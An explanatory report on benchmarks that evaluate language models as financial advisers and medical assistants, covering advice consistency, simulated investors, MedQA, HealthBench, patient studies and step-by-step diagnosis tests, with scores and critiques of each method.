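Here $m$ is the answer expected from facts such as age and wealth, $\rho$ is the reliability of the answer, and $R^2$ is the share of the variation in answers that those facts explain. In the survey, $\rho = 0.47$ and $R^2 = 0.21$, so $\lambda$ is 0.33. When a client's answer rises by one level, an adviser should therefore raise their estimate of the client's attitude by only a third of a level. The models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as that justifies.

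The size of this excess is uncertain. The 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews, and some people may really have become more cautious. If the answers had a reliability of 0.8, higher than that of any single question of this kind that Bakshi and colleagues know of, the ratio would fall to between 1.1 and 1.5. The calculation also assumes that a model given a note calling the answer very reliable advises as it would if it knew the person's attitude. The swings don't depend on these assumptions, and they were about as large in a second group, who answered twice within six months with no crisis in between.

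The standard is that a client whose situation and preferences haven't changed should receive much the same advice. A client whose attitude has changed could object if the advice stays the same. Consistent advice can also be unsuitable. An adviser who recommended 60% stocks to everyone would be consistent, but the recommendation would still be wrong for Daniel.

Attempts to make the advice steadier raise the same conflict. When Bakshi and colleagues added a note that the risk answer was unreliable, most models' advice moved less. But the average recommendation for clients who had refused all financial risk rose from 4% stocks to 22%. That might correct a careless answer, but it overrides a clear instruction from a client who meant it.

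Asking the client a clarifying question worked much better. In a scripted test, clients gave a risk answer one level away from their previous one. When the client had picked the wrong option, advice given immediately moved by 33.5 points on average, while advice given after one clarifying question moved by only 1.9 points. The models still adjusted their advice when the client confirmed the change. Real clients may reply less clearly than the scripted ones did. Still, a model can't get credit for asking if the test requires a percentage in the first reply.

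### Comparison with a life-cycle model

Economists have a theory that does produce a correct answer, at least under its own assumptions. A life-cycle model calculates how much a person should spend, save and hold in stocks at each age to get the most out of a lifetime's income. Leaving aside the chance of death, the person maximises

$$E\left[\sum_t \beta^t\, \frac{C_t^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

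where $E$ is the expected value, $C_t$ is spending in year $t$, $\beta$ is the weight the person gives to next year's well-being relative to this year's, and $\gamma$ measures their dislike of risk.

Choukhmane and colleagues asked 1,000 US adults to write their own requests for financial advice. They then simulated 1,000 people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year from age 22 to 89. For each simulated year, a program picked a request from a respondent of similar age, income and employment status and replaced its figures with the simulated person's. GPT-5.2 responded with advice, and a second model converted that advice into dollar amounts. Random changes in income, employment and market returns then determined the person's situation the following year.

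The advice broadly agreed with the theory. A third of the respondents owned no stocks, but almost everyone who followed the advice would own them, mostly through diversified funds. They would also reduce the share they held in stocks after about age 45. In every age group, more than 20% of respondents had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, while nearly all the simulated people had more than that by age 30.

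The details of GPT-5.2's advice differed more from the theory. To reproduce the advice, the life-cycle model needed a $\beta$ of 1.034, which describes someone who cares more about next year than this year. Over 98% of the retirement withdrawals GPT-5.2 recommended were at or below 4% of savings, in line with a popular rule of thumb, whereas the theory almost always prescribes more. When a simulated person lost their job and about half their income, GPT-5.2 recommended cutting spending by about half, even if they had ample savings.

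This assumes that the client's goals match those built into the model. A retiree who wants to leave money to their children could reasonably reject the model's optimum, because it gives no value to inheritances. The model also leaves out housing, so it doesn't cover Daniel's case. Choukhmane and colleagues acknowledge that precise optima depend on the model's specification, and they rely on broad principles to conclude that the advice would improve on people's current behaviour. The advice on job loss is harder to defend, since emergency savings are meant to cover gaps in income.

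The advice improved when the researchers supplied full financial details and asked for professional life-cycle planning. The estimated $\beta$ fell to 0.99 and spending became smoother. A score for advice therefore depends on who writes the question, and a benchmark with expertly worded questions may overstate the quality of the advice that ordinary users receive.

Choukhmane and colleagues added a statement of gender to otherwise identical requests, and GPT-5.2 recommended more stocks when the stated gender was male. Detecting this effect does not require a theory of the optimal stock share. The effect explained about a third of the gap between the stock shares recommended to men and women, and the rest came from differences in what they wrote.

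### Simulated investors and a compliance gate

The tests so far grade a recommendation, but a client may ignore it, misunderstand it or panic when prices fall. *SHIJIANBENCH* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests advisers on simulated investors, who talk to the adviser and then decide whether to buy, sell or hold. The simulation covers about 2,000 Chinese funds from February 2021 to January 2026. In each simulated investor, LLMs represent competing motives, such as fear of loss, hope of gain and the wish to follow others. The researchers adjusted the investors until their aggregate behaviour resembled that of 7,199 real users.

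Each investor goes through the same market history with and without the adviser, and the difference counts as the adviser's effect. The total score is

$$S = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the adviser breaks the compliance rules} \\ w_I S_I + w_B S_B + w_C S_C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$S_I$ covers the investor's returns and risk, and $S_B$ covers the value to the platform's business. For $S_C$, an LLM judge uses a rubric to grade the accuracy and personalisation of the messages. The compliance rules forbid promising guaranteed returns, understating risks, inventing facts and giving advice that conflicts with the client's constraints.

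| Adviser | Total | Investor | Content | Business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 63.01 | 64.09 | 80.98 | 50.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.68 | 64.08 | 76.69 | 50.75 |
| GPT-5 | 61.77 | 64.10 | 68.17 | 50.43 |
| Fixed rules using the client's profile | 61.09 | 64.85 | 56.28 | 50.34 |
| Fin-R1, a model trained for finance | 56.39 | 58.66 | 51.04 | 51.13 |
| Neutral information only | 53.96 | 60.99 | 15.37 | 48.67 |

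The totals in the table correspond to weights of 70% for the investor, 20% for business and 10% for content. A simple program with fixed suitability rules had the best results for the investor. DeepSeek V4's total is 1.92 points higher than the program's entirely because of content, which adds 2.47 points to its lead, while its slightly lower investor score subtracts 0.53. All the advisers passed the compliance gate, so the gate did not affect the ranking.

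Clients and regulators could dispute the business component, since an adviser who must act in the client's interest shouldn't earn points for helping the platform. The component makes little difference here because the business scores are so close together. A more serious objection is that the investor score depends on simulated people and a single period of market history. Gong and colleagues say that the benchmark can't replace tests with real investors. The benchmark also rewards good results, whereas suitability depends on what an adviser could reasonably have known at the time.

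An LLM judge can also compare whole conversations without tracking the investments. *Fund2Persona* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test advisers modelled on real fund managers in conversations with 50 simulated investors. The judge preferred them to a generic adviser in 51% of comparisons after three turns and in 69% after five. These results reflect the judge's preferences, which a client or a regulator may not share.

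### Rubrics written by experts

Exams for financial planners, which the Japanese benchmark JFinBench reuses, avoid most of these disputes by fixing the client's circumstances and accepting only one answer. Expert rubrics leave more room for judgment. PRBench, by Akyürek and colleagues, was the source of the earlier bank liquidity example, and its finance half has 600 tasks and 10,264 rubric criteria. Only 26% of these tasks take a non-expert's viewpoint, and many concern companies or banks, so the overall finance score is a weak measure of how well a model advises individuals.

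Its way of grading still suits such advice. One category of criteria credits an answer for stating its assumptions, asking a clarifying question or comparing scenarios when information is missing. Another covers the disclosure of risks. A hypothetical rubric for Daniel could look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Keeps at least 80% of the deposit money in cash or short-term bonds | +10 |
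| Explains that the two-year timeline limits his risk, despite his stated tolerance | +8 |
| Asks whether he could postpone the purchase, or states an assumption about it | +5 |
| Recommends a stock share above 40% | −10 |

The limits are loose enough to accept advisers who prepare for different market falls. But a grader can't use this rubric to check whether the same model would recommend more stocks for Maria. An adviser who kept every client in cash could meet the first criterion and avoid the penalty, so the grader would have to compare the model's advice to the two clients.

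Such a rubric is based on professional consensus. In PRBench, independent experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria they reviewed. Experts agreed less when applying the criteria, and two experts who graded the same answers reached a kappa of 0.59, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. LLM judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, though the judges also make errors.

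In November 2025, the best model scored 51% on all 600 finance tasks and 39% on the harder half. By October 2026, Muse Spark 1.3 led the Scale Labs leaderboard with 59.5%. Which set of tasks this score covers is not specified on the leaderboard, so the gain could be about 8.5 points if it covers all the tasks or about 20.5 if it covers only the harder half.

Professional consensus can also conflict with economic theory. A financial planner might give points for recommending that a retiree withdraw no more than 4% of their savings a year, while an economist using the life-cycle model would mark the same advice as an error.

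## Medicine: exam questions and health conversations

Medicine has many questions with agreed answers, because doctors have to pass exams before they can practise. The most widely used medical benchmark, MedQA, consists of these exam questions. Newer benchmarks use written conversations instead and grade the replies against rubrics that doctors wrote.

### MedQA

MedQA's English test set has 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, each with four options. A typical question describes a patient in a short paragraph and asks for the most likely diagnosis, the next test or the best treatment.

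A multiple-choice question might describe a 20-year-old with a severe headache that began suddenly the evening before, a stiff neck and pain when looking at light. The options are migraine, tension headache, a sinus infection and bleeding around the brain (subarachnoid haemorrhage). The sudden start and stiff neck point to bleeding, which needs emergency treatment. A doctor would also consider meningitis, but the model doesn't have to rule it out because it isn't among the options.

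Questions like this test whether a model knows the signs of many diseases and can combine several facts about one patient. The pass mark for people is about 60%. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, gave the whole test set to 15 configurations of general-purpose models in October 2026, without images or web access. A configuration is a model with a particular reasoning setting, which affects how much it works through a problem before answering. Eight of them show the range:

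| Model and reasoning setting | Correct answers | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low | 96.86% | $0.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 96.78% | $0.88 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, low | 95.52% | $0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, low | 95.13% | $1.40 |
| Kimi K2.5, reasoning on | 94.50% | $6.71 |
| GPT-6 Luna, low | 94.19% | $0.08 |
| Kimi K2.5, reasoning off | 85.00% | $0.13 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, no reasoning | 78.32% | $0.44 |

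The top two models differ by a single question, and even the weakest passed comfortably, so MedQA no longer separates the leading models. The test setup can affect a score more than the choice between those models does. GLM-5's score rose from 89.71% to 94.97% after Freyer and colleagues repeated the requests that had produced no usable answer.

A score near 97% is weak evidence of how a model would handle a consultation. The questions are public, so models may have seen them in training, and Freyer and colleagues did not measure whether or how often they had. Each question also supplies enough facts to choose an answer and lists the correct one among the options. In a consultation, a patient might not mention a symptom such as a stiff neck, and test results can leave the diagnosis uncertain.

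Models' scores depend on the answer options and their order. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a similar exam-style test in *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks. Models were often less accurate on the version that added a fifth, incorrect option and put the options in random order. On another small test, Grok 4's score varied by 11 points when they shuffled the options, but by 2 points when they repeated the questions in the same order.

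Exams also cover only a small part of medical work. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that about 64% of evaluations of LLMs in healthcare dealt only with licensing exams and diagnosis, while 5% used real patient records.

### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to test how models reply to realistic messages about health. Its 5,000 conversations cover 26 medical specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Each conversation ends with a message from a user, who may be a patient or a clinician, and the model writes the next reply. An LLM judge, GPT-4.1, checks the reply against a rubric for that conversation. According to TechRound, the rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in total, or nearly ten per conversation, and each criterion is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty.

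The criteria fall into five groups, which OpenAI calls axes. Suppose a user writes that a terrible headache came on suddenly last night and asks which painkiller to take. The rubric might include these hypothetical criteria:

| Axis | Hypothetical criterion |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Explains that a sudden, severe headache can be a sign of bleeding around the brain |
| Completeness | Lists other warning signs, such as a stiff neck or confusion |
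| Context awareness | Gives the emergency number for the user's country, or asks where the user is |
| Communication quality | Puts the advice to get emergency help first, in plain words |
| Instruction following | Answers the question about painkillers |

A reply that gives the right diagnosis but puts the emergency advice in the last paragraph could lose points here, whereas in MedQA the diagnosis alone would earn full marks.

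HealthBench also has two variants. HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 especially difficult conversations, and HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria that at least two doctors validated. The table gives OpenAI's scores for its own models out of 100. The first four rows come from a chart OpenAI published for GPT-5 in 2025, and the last two come from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Model | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
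|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
| o1 | 41.8 | 7.9 | 91.5 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 67.2 | 46.2 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 33.8 | 95.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 34.2 | 95.4 |

GPT-4o's zero on the hard conversations doesn't mean that it got nothing right, because HealthBench raises negative averages to zero.

More surprisingly, GPT-6 Astra scored about 10 points lower than GPT-5, an older model. Part of the reason may be that its answers are shorter. A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, even if the extra text makes it less useful. OpenAI therefore now adjusts scores for length:

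$$S_{\text{adj}} = S - k\,\frac{L-2000}{500}$$

Here $S$ is the original score, $L$ is the average answer length in characters, and $k$ is the number of points a model loses for every 500 characters above 2,000. Models whose answers average fewer than 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate. For HealthBench, $k$ is 2.99.

The length adjustment lowers GPT-5.5's score from 58.4 to 56.5, because its answers averaged 2,313 characters. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 1,760 characters, so its score rises from 56.9 to 58.3, which puts it ahead. OpenAI's chart for GPT-5 doesn't include answer lengths. If GPT-5's answers averaged about 3,500 characters, twice as long as GPT-6 Astra's, the adjustment would remove the whole gap, although other changes in the setup could also have contributed to it.

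HealthBench scores rose rapidly from GPT-4o to GPT-5 but have not kept rising as quickly since. OpenAI believes the benchmark is approaching a "noise ceiling", above which differences in score no longer reflect differences in quality. Flaws in the rubrics could produce such a ceiling.

Bedi and colleagues consider HealthBench a useful stress test for a chatbot that advises patients on its own, but argue that its rubrics favour exhaustive, cautious answers. A doctor using a model as an assistant would rather get a short answer and then ask a follow-up question. Doctors also spend much of their day on structured tasks that HealthBench leaves out, such as reviewing orders and writing notes.

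### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI's next benchmark, HealthBench Professional, covers some of that work. It was released in April 2026 and has 525 tasks in which clinicians ask for help with consultations, documentation or medical research. Doctors again wrote the conversations and the rubrics.

The first scores appeared with the launch of ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot that can search and cite medical literature. The April scores come from The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, and the September scores come from OpenAI's system card.

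| Who or what answered | Score | Published |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 | September 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | September 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.8 | September 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | April 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | April 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | April 2026 |
| Doctors | 43.7 | April 2026 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 | April 2026 |

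GPT-5.4 scored 10.9 points higher in ChatGPT for Clinicians than on its own, so a hospital that connects the plain model to its own software shouldn't expect the higher score. The models have improved quickly, and GPT-6 Astra now scores higher than GPT-5.4 did in ChatGPT for Clinicians. In OpenAI's internal tests, gains on HealthBench Professional predicted gains on other, held-out health evaluations much better than gains on the older HealthBench did.

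### The comparison with doctors

OpenAI asked doctors to write their own replies to the tasks, with web access but without AI. They averaged 43.7, which is 4.4 points below GPT-5.4 alone and 21 points below GPT-6 Astra. The doctors had unlimited time, so time pressure can't explain the gap.

The format might explain some of it. Doctors rarely write chat replies to medical questions, as OpenAI acknowledged when it made a similar comparison for the first HealthBench. They usually talk to a patient or colleague and can add whatever turns out to be missing. A doctor who answers a colleague in two sentences may leave out points that both of them know, and a grader using a rubric that lists those points will mark them as missing.

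OpenAI also designed the test, ran it on its own models and used GPT-5.4 as the judge. Doctors who work with OpenAI have reviewed more than 700,000 model responses, according to the company's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). Their feedback informs both the rubrics and ChatGPT's answers to health questions. The models have therefore been shaped by extensive feedback on the kind of answer that such rubrics credit, unlike a doctor who writes only a few replies.

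The selection of tasks worked against OpenAI's models. About a third of the tasks come from doctors who looked for weaknesses in the models, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would. Nobody selected tasks because doctors had answered them badly. GPT-5.4's lead over the doctors might therefore have been larger on a more ordinary mix of tasks. This disadvantage is probably smaller for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, which don't necessarily share the weaknesses that the doctors found.

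This is a good answer to the suspicion that OpenAI picked easy tasks for its models, but not to the objection about the rubrics, because a hard task can still have a rubric that favours a chatbot's way of writing.

A second comparison, from June 2026, used a panel of doctors instead of rubric scores from an LLM judge. The panel compared replies from several models with replies that other doctors had written, again without AI, to representative health conversations. Across 3,500 reviewed responses, the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, the version available to free users, higher than the doctors on every quality it assessed. It also found that GPT-5.5 Instant less often missed a warning sign or failed to ask for information it needed. OpenAI ran this study too, and the doctors still had to write chat replies.

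Together, the two comparisons make it likely that current models write better replies to typed health questions than doctors working without AI. Neither comparison included a physical examination or showed whether a patient understood the reply and acted on it.

### MedHELM and Medmarks

A hospital that wants to use a model for billing needs different evidence from a company that builds a chatbot for patients. Bedi and colleagues therefore worked with 29 clinicians to list 121 medical tasks in five categories and 22 subcategories. They assembled 35 benchmarks that together cover every subcategory. *Nature Medicine* published the study in January 2026, but the results below come from the May 2025 preprint, which tested nine models from that time.

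| Category | Range of average scores, 0 to 1 | Leading model |
|---|---|---|
| Patient communication and education | 0.76–0.89 | DeepSeek R1 |
| Writing clinical notes | 0.74–0.85 | DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini |
| Support for clinical decisions | 0.61–0.76 | o3-mini |
| Help with medical research | 0.65–0.75 | o3-mini |
| Administration and workflow | 0.53–0.63 | – |

The overall winner depends on how the results are combined. DeepSeek R1 had the highest *win rate*, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins. Each of the nine models was compared with the other eight on 35 benchmarks, which makes 280 comparisons per model. DeepSeek R1 won 66% of its comparisons and o3-mini won 64%. But o3-mini had the higher average score, 0.77 compared with 0.75. A win rate counts narrow and wide wins equally, so the model with the highest win rate may not have the highest average score.

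The categories are harder to compare with one another. Bedi and colleagues used a panel of three LLM judges to grade open-ended tasks, such as writing notes, but checked many structured tasks for an exact match. A judge can still give a high mark to a note with a small flaw, while a slightly wrong number may count as a complete failure. Models may be worse at administration than at writing to patients, but some of the difference in scores probably comes from the grading.

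Within the structured tasks, models did especially badly at assigning billing codes, calculating medical values from patient notes and writing database queries. They did best at extracting specific facts from notes. A hospital choosing a model for billing would learn more from the billing benchmark than from any overall ranking.

Medmarks, published in May 2026, includes 61 models and finds even larger changes in rank. One part has 19 benchmarks with answers that a program can check, including MedQA. The other part has open-ended tasks for LLM judges, including HealthBench. Warner and colleagues ran 12 models on both parts. These are the eight that ranked highest on checkable answers:

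| Model | Rank on checkable answers | Rank on open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 1 |
| GLM 4.7 | 5 | 9 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 6 | 5 |
| Baichuan M3 | 7 | 3 |
| gpt-oss 120b, high reasoning | 8 | 4 |

Newer versions have replaced many of these models, so the exact ranks matter less than the differences between the columns. A buyer choosing a model for patient questions by exam results would have picked Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which ranked eighth of 12 on open-ended tasks.

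Baichuan M3, a version of Qwen3 235B trained further for medicine, shows a similar split. Its win rate was slightly lower than Qwen3's on questions with checkable answers (59.8% against 60.3%) but clearly higher on open-ended ones (56.8% against 51.6%). On exam questions alone, the medical training would have appeared to achieve nothing.

MedHELM's results are also harder for outsiders to check than those of Medmarks. Of MedHELM's 35 benchmarks, 14 are private and another seven require permission to access, partly because they contain patient data. Anyone can rerun Medmarks, but developers can also train models on its questions.

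### When patients use the models themselves

All the benchmarks so far grade what a model writes. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether people make better decisions when they use a model. Between August and October 2024, they gave 1,298 UK adults everyday medical scenarios and asked them to imagine being the patient. Each participant had to choose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind that choice.

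Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. The control group mostly used a search engine or a trusted health website. Each group gave 600 responses.

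When given the scenarios directly, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%.

The control group, who used their usual sources, chose the right level of care about as often as the people with a chatbot. They were better at naming conditions, with odds 1.76 times as high.

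Records of the conversations show where the correct answers got lost:

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, at some point while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |

The first drop occurred mainly because users left out important details. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the information the model needed, and the user added more symptoms later in just seven of those. The second drop occurred because users didn't pick the right suggestion. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, 34% of which were correct, and users were only slightly better than chance at choosing among them.

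The models made mistakes too. In one scenario, the patient had a subarachnoid haemorrhage, the same kind of bleeding as in the exam question above. Two users described the symptoms in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap in identifying conditions. An answer counted as correct if it named any condition on the doctors' list, which favours longer answers, and people named only 1.33 conditions on average. The question about the level of care doesn't have this problem because everyone had to choose a single option, and the gap was much smaller there.

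Bean and colleagues also checked whether MedQA could have predicted the results. They gave the same three models 236 of its questions on the conditions in the scenarios. The models mostly scored above the pass mark, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well users did. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

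All three models are now old. Newer ones may ask for missing details more often, as OpenAI's panel of doctors found for GPT-5.5 Instant. That could reduce the first drop, but it might not help users choose among several suggestions. The participants were also only imagining their symptoms. Someone who is actually ill might describe their symptoms more fully, or might be too frightened to read a long reply carefully.

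Studies with more than a thousand people are slow and expensive, so many developers use an LLM to play the patient instead. When Bean and colleagues used GPT-4o this way, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right level of care in 57.3%, well above the real participants. Their results also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. Their success at naming the right conditions in each scenario was unrelated to that of real people, so a benchmark with simulated patients may not reveal which situations real patients would get wrong.

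## Medicine: reasoning through a clinical case

Many of the UK adults who asked a chatbot about hypothetical symptoms left out details that would have changed its advice. A good doctor would have asked for them. Clinical reasoning consists of deciding what to ask, which test to order, how much a new finding should change the suspected diagnosis, and when to start treatment despite some doubt.

Medical educators often describe skill with Miller's pyramid, whose levels, from the bottom up, are "knows", "knows how", "shows how" and "does". *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts the pyramid to language models. Exam questions such as those in MedQA test the lower two levels. The benchmarks in this section are meant to test "shows how", because they simulate a case but don't involve a patient whose health depends on the answer.

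Models still seem to be weaker when a case is incomplete. In April 2026, Rao and colleagues published a study of 21 models. The models were usually right about the final diagnosis but did worse at the *differential diagnosis*, the list of conditions that could explain the findings so far, according to HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026). However, *LLMs fall short on clinical reasoning tasks* notes that the researchers turned off web search and reasoning settings where they could, which may have affected the results a lot. In another study, OpenAI's o1, an older model that reasons before it answers, listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of 143 difficult hospital cases and put it first in 52%, according to epocrates, a medical reference service.

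### One case in two tests

An exam question might describe a 34-year-old woman who has been short of breath since yesterday. She has a sharp pain when she breathes in, a pulse of 110 and a swollen left calf, and she takes the contraceptive pill. The options are pneumonia, a panic attack, a strained muscle and a pulmonary embolism, which is a blood clot in the lungs. The swollen calf suggests that a clot formed in her leg and travelled to her lungs, so pulmonary embolism is clearly the best answer.

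In a step-by-step test, the model learns only that she is short of breath. It has to ask about her legs and her medicines, order a scan of the blood vessels in her lungs, and decide whether to give her a blood thinner before the result arrives. Four hypothetical models could all answer the exam question correctly and still do very different things here:

| What the model does | Exam question | Step-by-step test |
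|---|---|---|
| Never asks about her legs and diagnoses a panic attack | Correct | Wrong diagnosis |
| Orders a chest X-ray, sees that it is normal and stops looking | Correct | Wrong diagnosis |
| Finds the clot after ordering a brain scan and 20 blood tests | Correct | Right diagnosis at a high cost |
| Finds the clot but gives no treatment while she waits a day for the scan | Correct | Right diagnosis, but a dangerous delay |

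The exam doesn't reveal these errors because its author has already questioned the patient, examined her and picked out the findings that matter. In a step-by-step test, the first two errors show up in the diagnosis. The test detects the third if it counts costs, and the fourth only if it also grades treatment.

### Cases revealed step by step

*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024) turns exam questions into conversations among four language models. The model under test plays the doctor and has 20 turns. A second model plays the patient and is given the symptoms but not the diagnosis, a third supplies test results on request, and a fourth checks the doctor's conclusion.

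The results are now dated, but they showed how much the format matters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right in 62.1% of cases, GPT-4 in 51.6% and Llama 2 70B in 4.5%. A model's MedQA score only weakly predicted its score here. When GPT-4 had 10 turns instead of 20, its accuracy fell from 52% to 25%, probably because it couldn't collect enough information.

The simulation is the weak point. Three clinicians rated the patients 6.7 out of 10 for realism and the test results 6.3, and noted that some results lacked values a real laboratory would report. GPT-4's accuracy also fell from 52% to 46% when a weaker model played the patient, although with about 215 cases, a gap of that size could be chance.

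*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft benchmark that also assigns prices to visits and tests. It consists of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model being tested first reads two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions or orders tests until it commits to a diagnosis. A "gatekeeper" model holds the full case file and reveals a finding only if the tested model asks for it specifically. Each visit costs $300, and test prices come mainly from the price list of a large US health system.

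Many doctors and models asked for tests that the published case didn't mention. At first the gatekeeper replied that the result was not available, but this revealed that the test wasn't needed to reach the diagnosis. Nori and colleagues therefore had it invent results that fit the rest of the case. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged only eight as problematic.

| Who or what made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
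|---|---|---|
| 21 US and UK physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 in Microsoft's system, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 in Microsoft's system, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Microsoft's system makes one model play a panel of five doctors, including one who argues against the leading diagnosis and one who objects to wasteful tests. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. An exam question would probably have mentioned this at the start, but here the model had to ask. On its own, o3 suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

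These results date from 2025, and the comparison put the physicians at a disadvantage. All of them were generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist, and they couldn't search the web because the cases are online. More fundamentally, none of the 304 patients was healthy, so a model that suspected a rare disease in everyone could do well on this benchmark, and the results would not show how often it needlessly alarmed healthy people.

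### How much a new finding should count

A step-by-step test shows which diagnosis a model reaches, but not whether it weighed each finding correctly. Medical schools have an older exam for this, the *script concordance test*. Each question describes a patient, suggests a hypothesis and adds one new finding. The candidate rates how the finding changes the likelihood of the hypothesis, usually on a scale from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely).

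For the woman with breathing trouble, the hypothesis could be a clot in the lungs and the new finding a normal chest X-ray. A clot often leaves no clear sign on an X-ray, so the result changes little. But it makes pneumonia less likely, which could justify a slightly higher suspicion of a clot. Experts might reasonably differ, and the usual scoring rule gives partial credit for this reason:

$$\text{credit}(a) = \frac{n_a}{n_{\max}}$$

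Here $n_a$ is the number of panel members who chose answer $a$, and $n_{\max}$ is the number who chose the most popular answer. A hypothetical panel of ten might vote like this:

| Answer | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Credit | 0 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The ten experts would average only 0.77 on this question, so a model that scores 77% on such a test may be as good as they are.

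McCoy and colleagues collected 750 of these questions from 10 datasets for *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* and compared models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 fully qualified physicians. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises the version published in 2025, in which o3 scored highest of ten models with 67.8%, while GPT-4o scored 63.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.1%. The models matched or beat students on several of the exams but scored below senior residents and qualified physicians.

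The main problem was overconfidence. Models chose the ends of the scale too often and treated irrelevant findings as evidence. In the example above, a model that took the normal X-ray as strong evidence against a clot would answer −2, and with a real patient it might stop checking for one.

If experts rarely choose −2 or +2, the scoring rule lets a candidate gain points by avoiding both, without reasoning any better. A developer could probably raise a model's score just by telling it to give moderate answers. These scores also predate current models, although Warner and colleagues still include script concordance questions and AgentClinic in their 2026 suite.

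### Cases with the best clues removed

Another method is to give the model the same case several times, with less information each time. For *CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026), clinicians prepared five versions of each of 40 rare cases. GPT-4o-mini and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a small model trained for medicine, diagnosed every version. Four medically trained raters then graded both the answers and the reasoning, producing 5,600 scores.

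| Version of the case | GPT-4o-mini | HuatuoGPT-o1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 95.0% | 77.5% |
| Name of the diagnosis removed | 65.0% | 60.0% |
| Strongest clue also removed | 62.5% | 47.5% |
| Two strongest clues removed | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| Most major clues removed or made vague | 32.5% | 22.5% |

The first and last rows are published accuracies, and the middle three are calculated from the published failure rates. Ajmal M. and colleagues emphasise GPT-4o-mini's fall from 95.0% to 32.5%, which they attribute to missing information. But the full text could contain the name of the disease, and nearly half of the fall occurs when that name is removed, before the model loses any clinical evidence. Some of the rest is unavoidable, because once enough evidence is removed, even a specialist could not name a rare disease.

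The review of GPT-4o-mini's reasoning found that in 59 of the model's 86 wrong diagnoses, the correct disease appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer. If a benchmark graded only final answers, these cases would look like missing knowledge, even though the model had at least considered the right disease. But it may not have been close to choosing that disease, since a model that lists many possibilities will often include the right one.

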